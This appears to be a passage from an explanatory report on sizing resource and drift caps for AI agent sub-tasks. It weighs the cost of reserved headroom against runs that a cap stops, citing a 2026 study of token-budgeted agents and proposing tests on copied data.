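A two-day review can cost 30 in idle staff, and setting drift aside in advance also holds up work. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call usually costs. If the harness set aside five times the expected drift, a step likely to use 3 units would need 15, and an executor with 14 units free couldn't start it. The harness returns whatever the step doesn't use, but other sub-agents can't use it until then. Khan got close to the true cost by having a tokenizer count the tokens before each call, which took an extra second or two. Nothing can measure drift that precisely in advance, so the company should expect some of its headroom to go unused.

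Some of the work that a cap stops would have turned out well. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents each had a budget of 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap programs that could handle large workloads. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent declared itself finished, and many of the other runs ran out of budget. When the experimenters let the stopped runs continue, some improved substantially. But even with the extra tokens, the agents' programs didn't perform as well as the underlying models did when they answered directly.

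This suggests that a cutoff mostly ends runs that were going badly and occasionally ends one that needed only a little more. But the experiment measured tokens, and a drift cap may stop a different mix of work. A company could test this by continuing some stopped tasks on a copy of the data, where further drift harms nobody, and recording how many would have been worth finishing. A high number would be a reason to raise the next cap at the scheduled review.
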